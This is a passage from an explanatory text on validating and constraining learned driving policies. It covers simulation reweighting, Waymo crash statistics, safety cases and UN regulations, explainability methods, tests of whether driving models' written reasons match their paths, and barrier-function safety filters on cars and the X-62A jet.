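Reinforcement learning can help find the dangerous events. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic around the car to test it with dangerous manoeuvres, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses a similar idea and describes how it overcomes the shortage of crashes to learn from. Training starts from critical situations, and the uncritical steps are deleted from each drive so that the critical ones join together. If a minute of driving has 600 steps and only ten affect whether the car crashes, the learner passes the crash signal back through ten steps instead of 600, which greatly reduces the delay that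 slows a critic's learning.

The saving from reweighting matters most when simulation is slow. Without reweighting, Xiaomi's simple simulator could run 100 million 22-second drives in about four and a half hours at its training speed. A more realistic simulator that ran 1,000 times slower would take about six months.

Reweighting corrects only the probabilities that the engineer changed on purpose. If drivers really brake hard in one drive out of 2,000, five times as often as in the simulator's data, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate. If the simulated tyres also grip too well, so that the real policy would crash in 3 per cent of those drives instead of 1 per cent, the true rate is 15 times the estimate. Running more simulated drives would reduce the estimate's margin of error but wouldn't correct either mistake. An event that the simulator can't produce, such as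 a mattress falling off a lorry, adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. Gigaflow's figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents also comes from simulation, so it could have the same kinds of error.

Engineers can look for such errors by repeating some of the simulated drives on a test track, and by comparing common events, such as moderate braking, with road data. These checks test the simulator where data are plentiful, but give less assurance about the rare events that engineers wanted a simulator for.

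### What large fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 test vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode between 2009 and 2015. They had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with a death. This was too little driving to compare the vehicles' injury or death rates with those of human drivers.

Defenders of learned drivers can reply that large fleets now cover such distances in ordinary service. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Waymo researchers analysed the first 56.7 million in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers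 in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

These distances are long enough to compare injuries. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 44 injuries in 56.7 million miles, so a large reduction is easy to detect. The expected number of deaths over the same distance is only 0.6. Even over 127 million miles it is 1.4, and drivers no safer than the national average would have a 25 per cent chance of causing no deaths. A growing fleet can drive the 272 million miles needed for the simplest claim about deaths, but the 11.2 billion needed to show a 20 per cent improvement would take much longer.

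The comparison also depends on the human figures. Companies have to report even minor crashes of automated cars, whereas human drivers often don't report theirs. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 per cent of all crashes and 25 per cent of injuries go unreported, so how the analysis corrects for this can change the result considerably. The correction matters less for serious injuries, which people rarely conceal. Peer review is a check on the method, but the analysis still comes from the company whose cars it assesses.

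The distance also covers many versions of the software, so it is good evidence about how Waymo develops and releases its system, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

Waymo measured the safety of a whole driving system, not of a model-free policy driving alone. Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar with detailed maps, and learned networks are only part of the system that turns these inputs into driving. The fleet record shows that a system with large learned parts can drive with few serious crashes, but not how safe those networks would be by themselves, or whether one trained only by trial and error would do as well. None of the reinforcement-learning policies described earlier has a published road record of comparable length.

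### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

Proofs, simulations and road tests each leave gaps, so developers combine them in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's guide to the new UN rules, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The developer states claims and gives the reasoning and evidence for each.

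For a learned driver, the main claim might be that the car is at least as safe as a careful human driver on the mapped streets of one city in dry weather. Engineers call such a range of conditions the operational design domain. The developer then divides the claim into smaller ones:

- The car follows its lane without growing oscillations at every permitted speed. The evidence could be track tests with the steering delays measured on the production vehicle.
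- It seldom crashes when another driver brakes hard or cuts in. Here the developer could use reweighted simulations, along with track tests that show how far the simulator is wrong.
- It stops safely when rain begins or a sensor fails, which engineers can test by switching off sensors on purpose.
- The cars on the road run the same weights that the engineers tested. Version records can show this.

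An assessor then looks for gaps. If the simulator has never produced the right stopping distance on wet leaves, for example, the second claim doesn't hold in autumn. A weak argument can still look complete, so the review depends heavily on how well the assessor understands learned systems.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, is built around such a safety case. It lists hazards and topics that the developer must address, including machine learning, and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a minimum test distance or a type of software. After retraining, the developer must check which of the old arguments still hold.

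ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which the standards body ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the selection of training and test data, and monitoring after release, and calls for an argument that the evidence is sufficient. Carmakers follow the specification voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

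### The UN rules on automated driving

The first worldwide rules date from June 2026, when a vehicle forum at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) gives 24 June as the adoption date for the Global Technical Regulation.

Neither text became binding on adoption. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received Regulation No. 185 on 28 July, and countries have six months from the notice to object. The regulation therefore can't enter into force before late January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted it, also expects January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect through national law. According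 to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement should begin adopting all or part of the regulation, or tell the forum why it can't.

The manufacturer must submit a safety case and run a safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life). UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, as well as monitoring after release. A session report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with a pass mark. A developer can't obtain approval just by driving a fixed number of kilometres.

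According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Bennett Jones, an autonomous driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and may not rely on learning that modifies it in real time. A manufacturer could still use reinforcement learning during development, but it would have to freeze the weights before release, so customers' cars could not keep learning from their mistakes as the Twizy did on its private road.

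Regulators have also considered the weakness of simulated evidence. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), which came shortly before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In the hard-braking example, the developer would have to state where the one-in-10,000 figure comes from and which road surfaces the tyre equations cover.

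### Whether the network has to be explainable

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 do not require a network to be explainable for approval. A developer may use explanations as evidence, for example to show that a policy brakes for the pedestrian and not for the crossing's painted stripes, but can also cite tests, monitoring and backup systems.

The UN rules appear to follow the same approach. NHTSA's outline of the draft has six headings, ranging from driving performance and interaction with users to the safety case and later monitoring, and none of them is explainability. Gardner describes the adopted rules as technology-neutral and performance-based, and a general ban on uninterpretable networks would fit poorly with such rules.

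Approval authorities still have to judge how a manufacturer developed its network, but many lack a frame of reference for auditing this work, according to a proposal to UNECE for a working group on AI. UNECE has received a request to authorise further amendments to both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029, so the requirements for learned systems may become more specific.

CTV News reports that the new rules require vehicles to record and store safety-relevant information, which investigators can use after a crash. The recordings can show when the car detected a cyclist and when it braked, but not why the network braked so late.

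## Why a driving policy's decisions are hard to explain

After a crash, engineers want to know why the car acted as it did. This is hard to work out with a policy network because, unlike an explicit model, it leaves no prediction to compare with what happened. It also has no separate parts, so engineers can't find the faulty one and repair it.

### One unexpected brake

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard for a pedestrian who never leaves the pavement, and the car behind almost hits it. If a model-based planner was driving, an engineer can work backwards through its log:

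1. The planner rejected every path without hard braking, because each led to a predicted collision 1.8 seconds later.
2. The pedestrian was 25 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to the side of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. In 1.8 seconds the car would cover the 25 metres and the pedestrian the 2.5.
3. The video confirms the measured position and speed, but the pedestrian stopped at that moment. The prediction was 2.5 metres out because the planner's equations assume that people keep walking.

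The fault is therefore in the part that predicts how pedestrians move. The engineer can change it and replay the recording to check that the car no longer brakes hard. Replaying recordings of people who did step out will show whether the change has made the car less safe.

If a policy network was driving, the log contains the same sensor data, the brake command and the outputs of thousands of neurons. The engineer can replay the input, get the same command, and then edit the input to see how the command changes. Suppose the car brakes half as hard with the pedestrian deleted, and not at all with a parked van deleted too. Both mattered, but the log has no predicted position for the pedestrian to compare with the video. The policy may respond to people who are about to step out, or to any person next to a van, because that combination often came before a crash in training. The engineer also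 can't replace just one part, because the same weights determine every command. The usual repair is to add similar scenes, retrain, and then test the whole policy again.

In practice, model-based planners are also partly hard to explain, because they rely on neural networks to detect objects. If a network misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian, engineers could tell from the log which part failed but not why.

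### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. One way to make one is to blur each small region in turn and measure how much the output changes. If the map for the unexpected brake is brightest on the pedestrian, it still doesn't show why the pedestrian mattered. The map would look the same whether the policy braked because the pedestrian seemed about to step out or because it brakes for anybody near the kerb.

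Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps to explain policies trained by deep reinforcement learning on Atari games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the policy's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game and making new maps:

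- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the policy aimed at gaps. When the researchers moved the gap to the left the brightness faded, and when they moved it to the right it grew. Moving the ball and paddle across as well did not restore the original pattern.
- In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Changing the displayed score made the policy play worse, by different amounts for different changes, while the maps stayed almost the same.
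- Amidar's enemies seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements showed no meaningful link with distance, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

The maps were still useful in the second case. They highlighted the displayed score, which shouldn't matter to a player, and the experiment confirmed that the policy depended on it. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploring a policy's behaviour, not for explaining it. They tested only games, but a driving simulator allows the same kind of experiment. An engineer could move the pedestrian back from the kerb, or replace the pedestrian with a litter bin, and see whether the car still brakes.

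### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Engineers can also replace the network with something simpler. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the gap ahead is less than 12 metres, in which each answer leads to another question or to a command. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, a method that trains a tree to copy a network:

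1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Label each state with the command the network would give there.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the value of the state minus the value of the worst command available in it.
4. Train a new tree on all the data so far, favouring states with high weights, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

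On an empty road, the state might have a value of 40 and the worst command a value of 38, which gives a weight of 2. Behind a braking lorry, the state might also have a value of 40 but the worst command only 5, which gives a weight of 35. Training therefore uses more of the tree's splits for states where a mistake would lose a lot of value.

In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final commands) matched the network's perfect score. Without the weights, an equally good tree needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues could calculate in under three seconds how far an input would have to change to alter the tree's command. For a network given the same inputs, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of five cases and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

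Engineers can also repair a tree by hand. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in tests, but a verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one node with a safer command for such positions, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof required the equations of the simplified game. The researchers had no such equations for the real Atari game, so they could not prove the same there.

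The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the mistake came from copying it into a tree. The network can also have faults that the tree lacks. A developer who wants the tree's guarantees therefore has to use the tree to drive the car and accept any loss of performance. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the tree scored about 4 per cent less than the network and needed 9,757 nodes.

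*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through such deep trees. An engineer can trace one decision in the Pong tree by answering at most 16 questions, but the tree has 385 possible endings. It may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

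The Pong tree's inputs were also a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. A tree whose inputs were the brightness of individual pixels would be just as easy to trace, but its rules would explain very little.

### Readable outputs along the way

Developers can keep the network and have the system also produce information that people can read. The MILER researchers, for example, could trace their vehicle's unexpected stop in the rain to an error in its map without explaining the policy.

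A system can also record the options it compared. According to Digital Trends, SafeDrive, a driving model from Seoul National University, generates several paths, scores each for safety and takes the best. If the car braked unexpectedly, an engineer could look up the score for driving on. That would narrow the search for the cause, though the engineer might still not be able to tell why the network gave a low score.

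A critic can provide similar clues. The critic in *DriveZero*'s DriveRL predicts a separate value for each term of the reward, and these values add up to the total. If only the collision value fell just before the car braked, the critic was predicting a crash rather than, say, a missed goal. But the reward multiplies together six criteria for safety, compliance and comfort, so a sum can't separate their effects. The critic also doesn't help choose the command unless DriveRL's search is switched on.

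### Driving models that write out their reasons

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a driving path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that first writes a short reason, for example that it is stopping for a stop sign and crossing traffic. A second network then plans about six seconds of driving from the images, the car's recent motion and the text.

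This policy isn't purely model-free. It is trained mostly by imitating recorded human driving, including 700,000 video segments with reasons attached. Reinforcement learning comes last, and part of its reward depends on how close the path is to the human driver's. The planning network also outputs accelerations and curvatures, which simple equations of motion turn into a path.

The reasons used in training come from human annotators or a language model, not from the drivers. To label a segment, an annotator lists possible causes visible in the two seconds before a manoeuvre, watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and then links the two. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) also infers reasons from recorded motion, and notes that the same motion can have different causes. A driver who slowed down near a school may have been reacting to a child, the speed limit or a missed turning.

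NVIDIA warns that a model trained only by imitation can write explanations that cite causes absent from the scene or contradict its own path. The reinforcement learning stage therefore adds two rewards for these explanations. Another AI model grades their quality from 0 to 5, and a fixed rule gives 1 if the manoeuvre described matches the path and 0 if it doesn't. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency by 37 per cent.

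Training with reasons also improved the driving. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. The car left the road in 11 per cent of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, down from 17 per cent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but that is a difference of about one scenario.

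Neither result shows that the text determines the path. The consistency reward is 1 whether the path follows the text or the text merely describes a path that the images had already determined. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, recognises this possibility and calls for tests that intervene.

### Changing the reasons to see whether the path changes

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reason, altered the text and had the model plan again from the same images. They then measured how far the planned path shifted and subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase, to exclude the effect of rewording. The percentages below compare the remaining shift with the shift caused by blanking out the cameras.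 The last column shows how often a stated move to the left or right matched the side on which the path ended.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten to contradict the original | Decision taken from another scene | Stated side matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 1% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% | 71 of 155 |

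The figures for ORION come from a different set of scenes. For ORION and AutoVLA, having text mattered more than what the text said. AutoVLA's stated direction still matched its path in 89 per cent of cases, possibly because both follow the navigation instruction the model receives. In that case, they would agree even if neither influenced the other.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to the content. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link, since Alpamayo-1.5 had gone through it and the Alpamayo-R1 weights in this test had not. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction matched its path less than half the time.

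The direction test may be too harsh, because it uses only the end point of the path. At 10 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 500 metres shifts the end of a six-second path sideways by 3.6 metres. That shift would hide a half-metre swerve in the opposite direction to avoid a parked car.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had cited as the reason for its decision. The model's new explanation no longer mentioned it, so the explanations do depend on what the cameras show. But the path did not always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed about the same.

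In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions about cause and effect in traffic and found almost no correlation between correct answers and path errors (r = −0.1). With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. When they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones in one scene, its path did not change. A result from a single scene is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the limited effects that Manalu and colleagues measured over hundreds of scenes.

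A weak link between a driving model's written reasons and its planned path can make a car safer. If the reasons wrongly describe the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still brake, but then the reasons don't explain the braking. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen the link by also training on reasons that imply a different manoeuvre. If this works, the reasons will explain more, but a wrong reason will also do more harm.

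### Felt trust and justified trust

A fluent explanation can make people trust a car more without making it safer. Felt trust is people's willingness to rely on the car, and justified trust is the amount of reliance that the evidence supports. A passenger who has read sensible explanations of the car's decisions on 1,000 crash-free trips may feel very confident. But by the rule of three, those trips support only the claim that the car crashes at most once per 333 trips, which would be a very poor safety record.

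People can also trust a car too little, for example by avoiding one with an excellent record because nobody can explain its decisions. A driver supervising the car stops watching the road if they trust it too much, and overrides good decisions if they trust it too little.

An explanation adds to justified trust only if it is true of the policy. If a car braked because of a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian should change the command. Atrey and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues tested explanations this way, and many failed even though they sounded plausible.

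### Is a good record enough?

People often want a driving policy's decisions explained so that they can fix its mistakes. An engineer who doesn't know why the car braked has to retrain the policy by trial and error, and may remove one case of unwanted braking while introducing another. Explanations also matter for liability, because a court may have to divide the blame for a crash between the carmaker, a sensor supplier and the person supervising the car. Recordings show what the car did, but may not show whose component was at fault.

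Explanations also matter when conditions change. The Amidar policy played well while depending on the displayed score, and ordinary games would not have revealed this. A driving policy might brake for the painted stripes of a crossing rather than the people on it. It would pass tests where the paint was fresh but fail to brake for people where the paint had worn away.

The opposing view is that measured performance is enough, as it largely is for human drivers. People get a licence by passing a test, without anyone examining how their brains reach decisions. Drivers' explanations are also unreliable, since someone who braked late may sincerely give a reason that only came to mind afterwards. A court can often judge from recordings whether a car drove as a careful person would have, without looking inside the network. A long enough record on the road also shows how often a car crashes, which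 even a true explanation does not.

The comparison with people is limited, because a short driving test relies on what examiners already know about people in general. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat, and will recognise a fallen tree as an obstacle without having practised for it. Nobody can assume this of a network, so it needs much more testing than a person does.

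An explanation therefore adds more when tests have covered less of the driving. If a policy has driven millions of kilometres on the same streets with unchanged weights, its record is better evidence of safety than any account of its reasoning. Much less of that record applies after the company retrains the policy or moves it to a city with heavy snow. Saliency maps and written reasons can then help engineers decide what to test first, such as whether the car still stops at a crossing when snow covers the stripes.

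## Limiting a learned policy with an explicit model

Engineers who can't fully verify, test or explain a policy can limit its effect on the car by giving a component with an explicit model, such as a formula for braking distance, some control over the commands. Three systems described earlier use models in other ways. MILER's trajectory alignment makes the real car follow a simulated one, DriveRL's search simulates several options before choosing, and the MPC-inspired controller builds limits into the form of the policy. Designs that use a model to restrict a separate policy differ mainly in how much freedom they leave that policy.

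### Correcting a conventional controller

In residual learning, a conventional controller drives the car and the network only adds a correction:

u = u_base + ω · u_net

Here u_base is the conventional command, u_net is the network's output, and ω is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. If the network can output up to 25 degrees of steering in either direction and ω is 0.2, it can change the steering by at most 5 degrees. The car can already drive when training begins, which avoids most of the early crashes. But a 5-degree change may be too small for the network to learn a much better line through a bend, and it can still steer the car into a wall if it is in the wrong direction.

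Trumpp and colleagues also tested ordinary residual learning on their racing cars. In simulation, on six tracks not used for training, the conventional path-following controller never crashed. With a learned correction added, the car crashed 0.22 times per lap on average and 1.24 times on the worst track. A reliable base controller therefore doesn't guarantee safe driving if the correction is large enough to override it.

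Their own method, α-RPO (attenuated residual policy optimisation), is the one mentioned earlier, which phases out the base controller over the first quarter of training. The average command is

u = (1 − α) · u_base + u_net

and α rises evenly from 0 to 1 during that first quarter. Suppose the base controller steers 10 degrees into a bend where 8 would be better. At first the network only has to contribute −2 degrees. When α reaches 0.5, the base contributes 5 degrees and the network has to add 3. Once α is 1, the network has to supply all 8 degrees itself.

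Each rise in α changes how the car drives, even if the network's weights stay the same. α-RPO therefore collects a batch of driving with the old α, raises α, and then updates the weights. PPO compares the new policy's probabilities with those of the policy that collected the data, so the update can compensate for the base controller's smaller share. Training was less stable without this step.

During training, the car hit a wall fewer than 1,500 times, far less often than with plain PPO. The best policy then completed five laps of a real track in 30.5 seconds, compared with 34.4 for the best plain PPO policy and 40.2 for a conventional controller that steers towards the widest gap. The path-following controller used in training needs the car's position on a map, which the simulator supplies. The finished network doesn't use that position, so the software on the car can be simpler.

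Trumpp and colleagues' method improves training, but it doesn't remove the reasons to distrust the policy. The finished network still has no explicit limit on its commands, and they themselves call it "non-verifiable".

### Changing each command as little as possible

A safety filter lets the policy propose any command and changes only those that could lead to an unsafe state. One way to build it uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits a command only if

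dh/dt ≥ −κ · h

where κ is a positive constant. Far inside the safe region, h may fall quickly. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, provided that the model used to calculate dh/dt is right and the car can always carry out a permitted command.

For car following, let v be the car's speed, v_L the speed of the car ahead, d the gap between them and b the maximum braking of both cars. A suitable function is

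h = d − 5 + v_L²/(2b) − v²/(2b)

with distances in metres. This is the gap that would remain, beyond a reserve of 5 metres, if both cars braked as hard as possible until they stopped. To be safe, the filter assumes that the car ahead is braking at b right now. Its braking then cancels its own forward motion in the formula, which leaves

dh/dt = −v · (1 + u/b)

where u is the following car's acceleration. Putting this into the barrier condition gives a limit on u:

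u ≤ b · (κh/v − 1)

With b at 8 m/s² and κ at 1 per second, a policy that requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² gets these results:

| Own speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m | 25 m | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 15 m | 10 m | −4.0 m/s² | −4.0 m/s² |
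| 20 m/s | 10 m/s | 30 m | 6.25 m | −5.5 m/s² | −5.5 m/s² |

The limit never requires braking harder than b, so in this model the car can always obey it. A higher κ would let the car drive closer and brake later. A filter that adjusts steering and braking together usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the policy's.

Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, uses a similar calculation but allows for a delay. Its minimum gap is

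d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v_L²/(2b₂)

where ρ is the response time, a is the most the car might accelerate before it responds, b₁ is the braking it is certain to achieve, and b₂ is the hardest the car ahead could brake. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a response time of half a second, a at 2, b₁ at 6 and b₂ at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 22 metres, of which the response time accounts for more than 10.

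If the gap gets shorter than this, the car has to brake. The scheme has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and blocked views. It aims to ensure that the car doesn't cause a crash, but another driver can still hit a car that follows every rule.

### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024, their filter, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified to test experimental flight software. It limited a human pilot's commands, but it could have limited a learned policy's commands in the same way.

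Guardrails doesn't search for the smallest change. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The computer simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's present state, and h is the smallest safety margin during the turn. The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. The backup has 5 per cent of the control when βh is 3, about half when βh is 0.7, and all of it when h is 0.

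In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude and airspace limits. The g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real control system's response was more complicated than the simple model's. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, λ fluctuated and the aircraft bobbed up and down slightly. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this with a more forceful filter, but the pilot would have had less control. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

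*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) is closer to the case of a learned driver. It describes a barrier filter around a neural network that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the filter in a detailed simulation of the X-62A and had to tune the filter's parameters to keep the aircraft within the simulation's other constraints.

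### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a switching design, the policy's commands go to the car unchanged until a monitor detects danger. Then a simpler controller, which engineers have verified separately, takes over completely. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way with human pilots. When it predicts a crash into terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

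The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. In the car-following example, suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the backup is full braking. If the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s while the car ahead brakes fully, h falls by about 2.5 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch before h drops below 2.5 metres. It also needs a larger threshold for handing control back to the policy, or the car could alternate between accelerating and braking hard.

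To make this argument, engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, but they don't have to analyse the policy. Su and colleagues did this for a backup that takes over when the policy's input arrives late. Such a proof still holds after retraining if the new policy's commands stay within the same range, but engineers have to re-estimate how often the car will need the backup.

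### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest test of its kind as of 2023. The learned controllers could control the cars' speed but not steer. One type commanded the acceleration directly, and the other worked through the car's adaptive cruise control, the conventional system that keeps a set speed and distance. A central server supplied target speeds based on traffic data that were about three minutes old.

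Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) developed an acceleration controller for this stretch of road and tested it in simulation. Their paper, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the controller's exact limits. The cars in the 2022 test may not have used quite the same values.

- The policy could request anything from braking at 3 m/s² to accelerating at 1.5 m/s².
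- If the gap exceeded both 120 metres and six seconds of driving, a fixed rule replaced the request with full permitted acceleration.
- If the estimated time to a collision fell to six seconds, a failsafe replaced the request with braking at 3 m/s².
- A final limit kept the speed between 0 and 35 m/s.

As a safety margin, the failsafe overstated the car's own speed by about 13 per cent plus 1 m/s. When both cars were travelling at 30 m/s, it therefore calculated a closing speed of 5 m/s and began to brake at a gap of 30 metres.

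These limits prevent the policy from gradually closing in on the car ahead, but they don't cover an emergency stop. If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, it would stop in 56 metres. The learned controller's car, braking at no more than 3 m/s², would need 150 metres. With a gap of 30 metres, it would need 64 metres more than it had, so the driver or a separate emergency braking system would have to brake harder. Lichtlé and colleagues chose the failsafe's numbers heuristically rather than deriving them from a worst case.

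In simulation, equipping 4 per cent of the vehicles with the controller cut fuel use by more than 15 per cent in traffic with strong waves. Smoothing traffic requires only gentle changes in speed, so the policy needed little authority over the vehicle. This makes it easier to limit than a policy for overtaking or avoiding a pedestrian.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A flew with learned policies before it flew with Guardrails. The first of these flights took place in early December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme trained software agents to dogfight. It flew 21 test flights up to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

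The agents had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres within preset limits. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, a safety trip system disengaged the experimental software. The safety pilots on board could also disengage it at any time. The team also made the tests harder in stages. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the agents first flew defensive manoeuvres and only later head-on attacks against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

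Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or about 4,800 lines per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the trip system with making this pace possible, because the team could update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours without creating a new airworthiness problem. The safety argument rested on the trips and the pilots, which did not change with each agent update.

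Kohler, writing for the Air Force, reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That statement doesn't cover the other flights. Even if all 21 flights had gone without an intervention, the rule of three would only support the claim that at most about one flight in seven needs one. The dogfights also took place in controlled airspace with trained pilots watching, whereas a driverless car has nobody on board to take over.

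Later work added more constraints in software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* mentions safety constraints among the recent additions and reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, with an AI agent that used a real infrared sensor.

### Pairing a learned driver with a conventional one

Carmakers have begun to sell a similar arrangement. NVIDIA announced Halos, its safety system for automated vehicles, in March 2025. Marco Pavone, who leads the company's research on automated vehicles, gave the reason in the announcement: models that go directly from sensors to driving "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can't design and check them part by part.

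A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) describes a large network that turns sensor data into a driving plan, running alongside a conventional chain of separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails check the network's plan, accounting for anomalies and uncertainty, and the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback.

According to NVIDIA, the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this kind of pairing, with an AI driver and a parallel "classical safety stack". The company's current page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes combining its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. Alpamayo learned mostly by imitation, so these products are not examples of model-free reinforcement learning, but they address the same problem of trusting a network that nobody can verify.

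All of these are the company's own claims. The brief lists 22,000 safety monitors and 7 million lines of assessed code, which show how much work went into the system but not how often it prevents a crash. The certificate it lists from the inspection company TÜV SÜD covers NVIDIA's operating system, not the network's driving. An outsider can't judge the pairing from the brief because it doesn't include figures for how often the guardrails reject the network's plan, how many of those rejections are unnecessary, or how many bad plans they accept.

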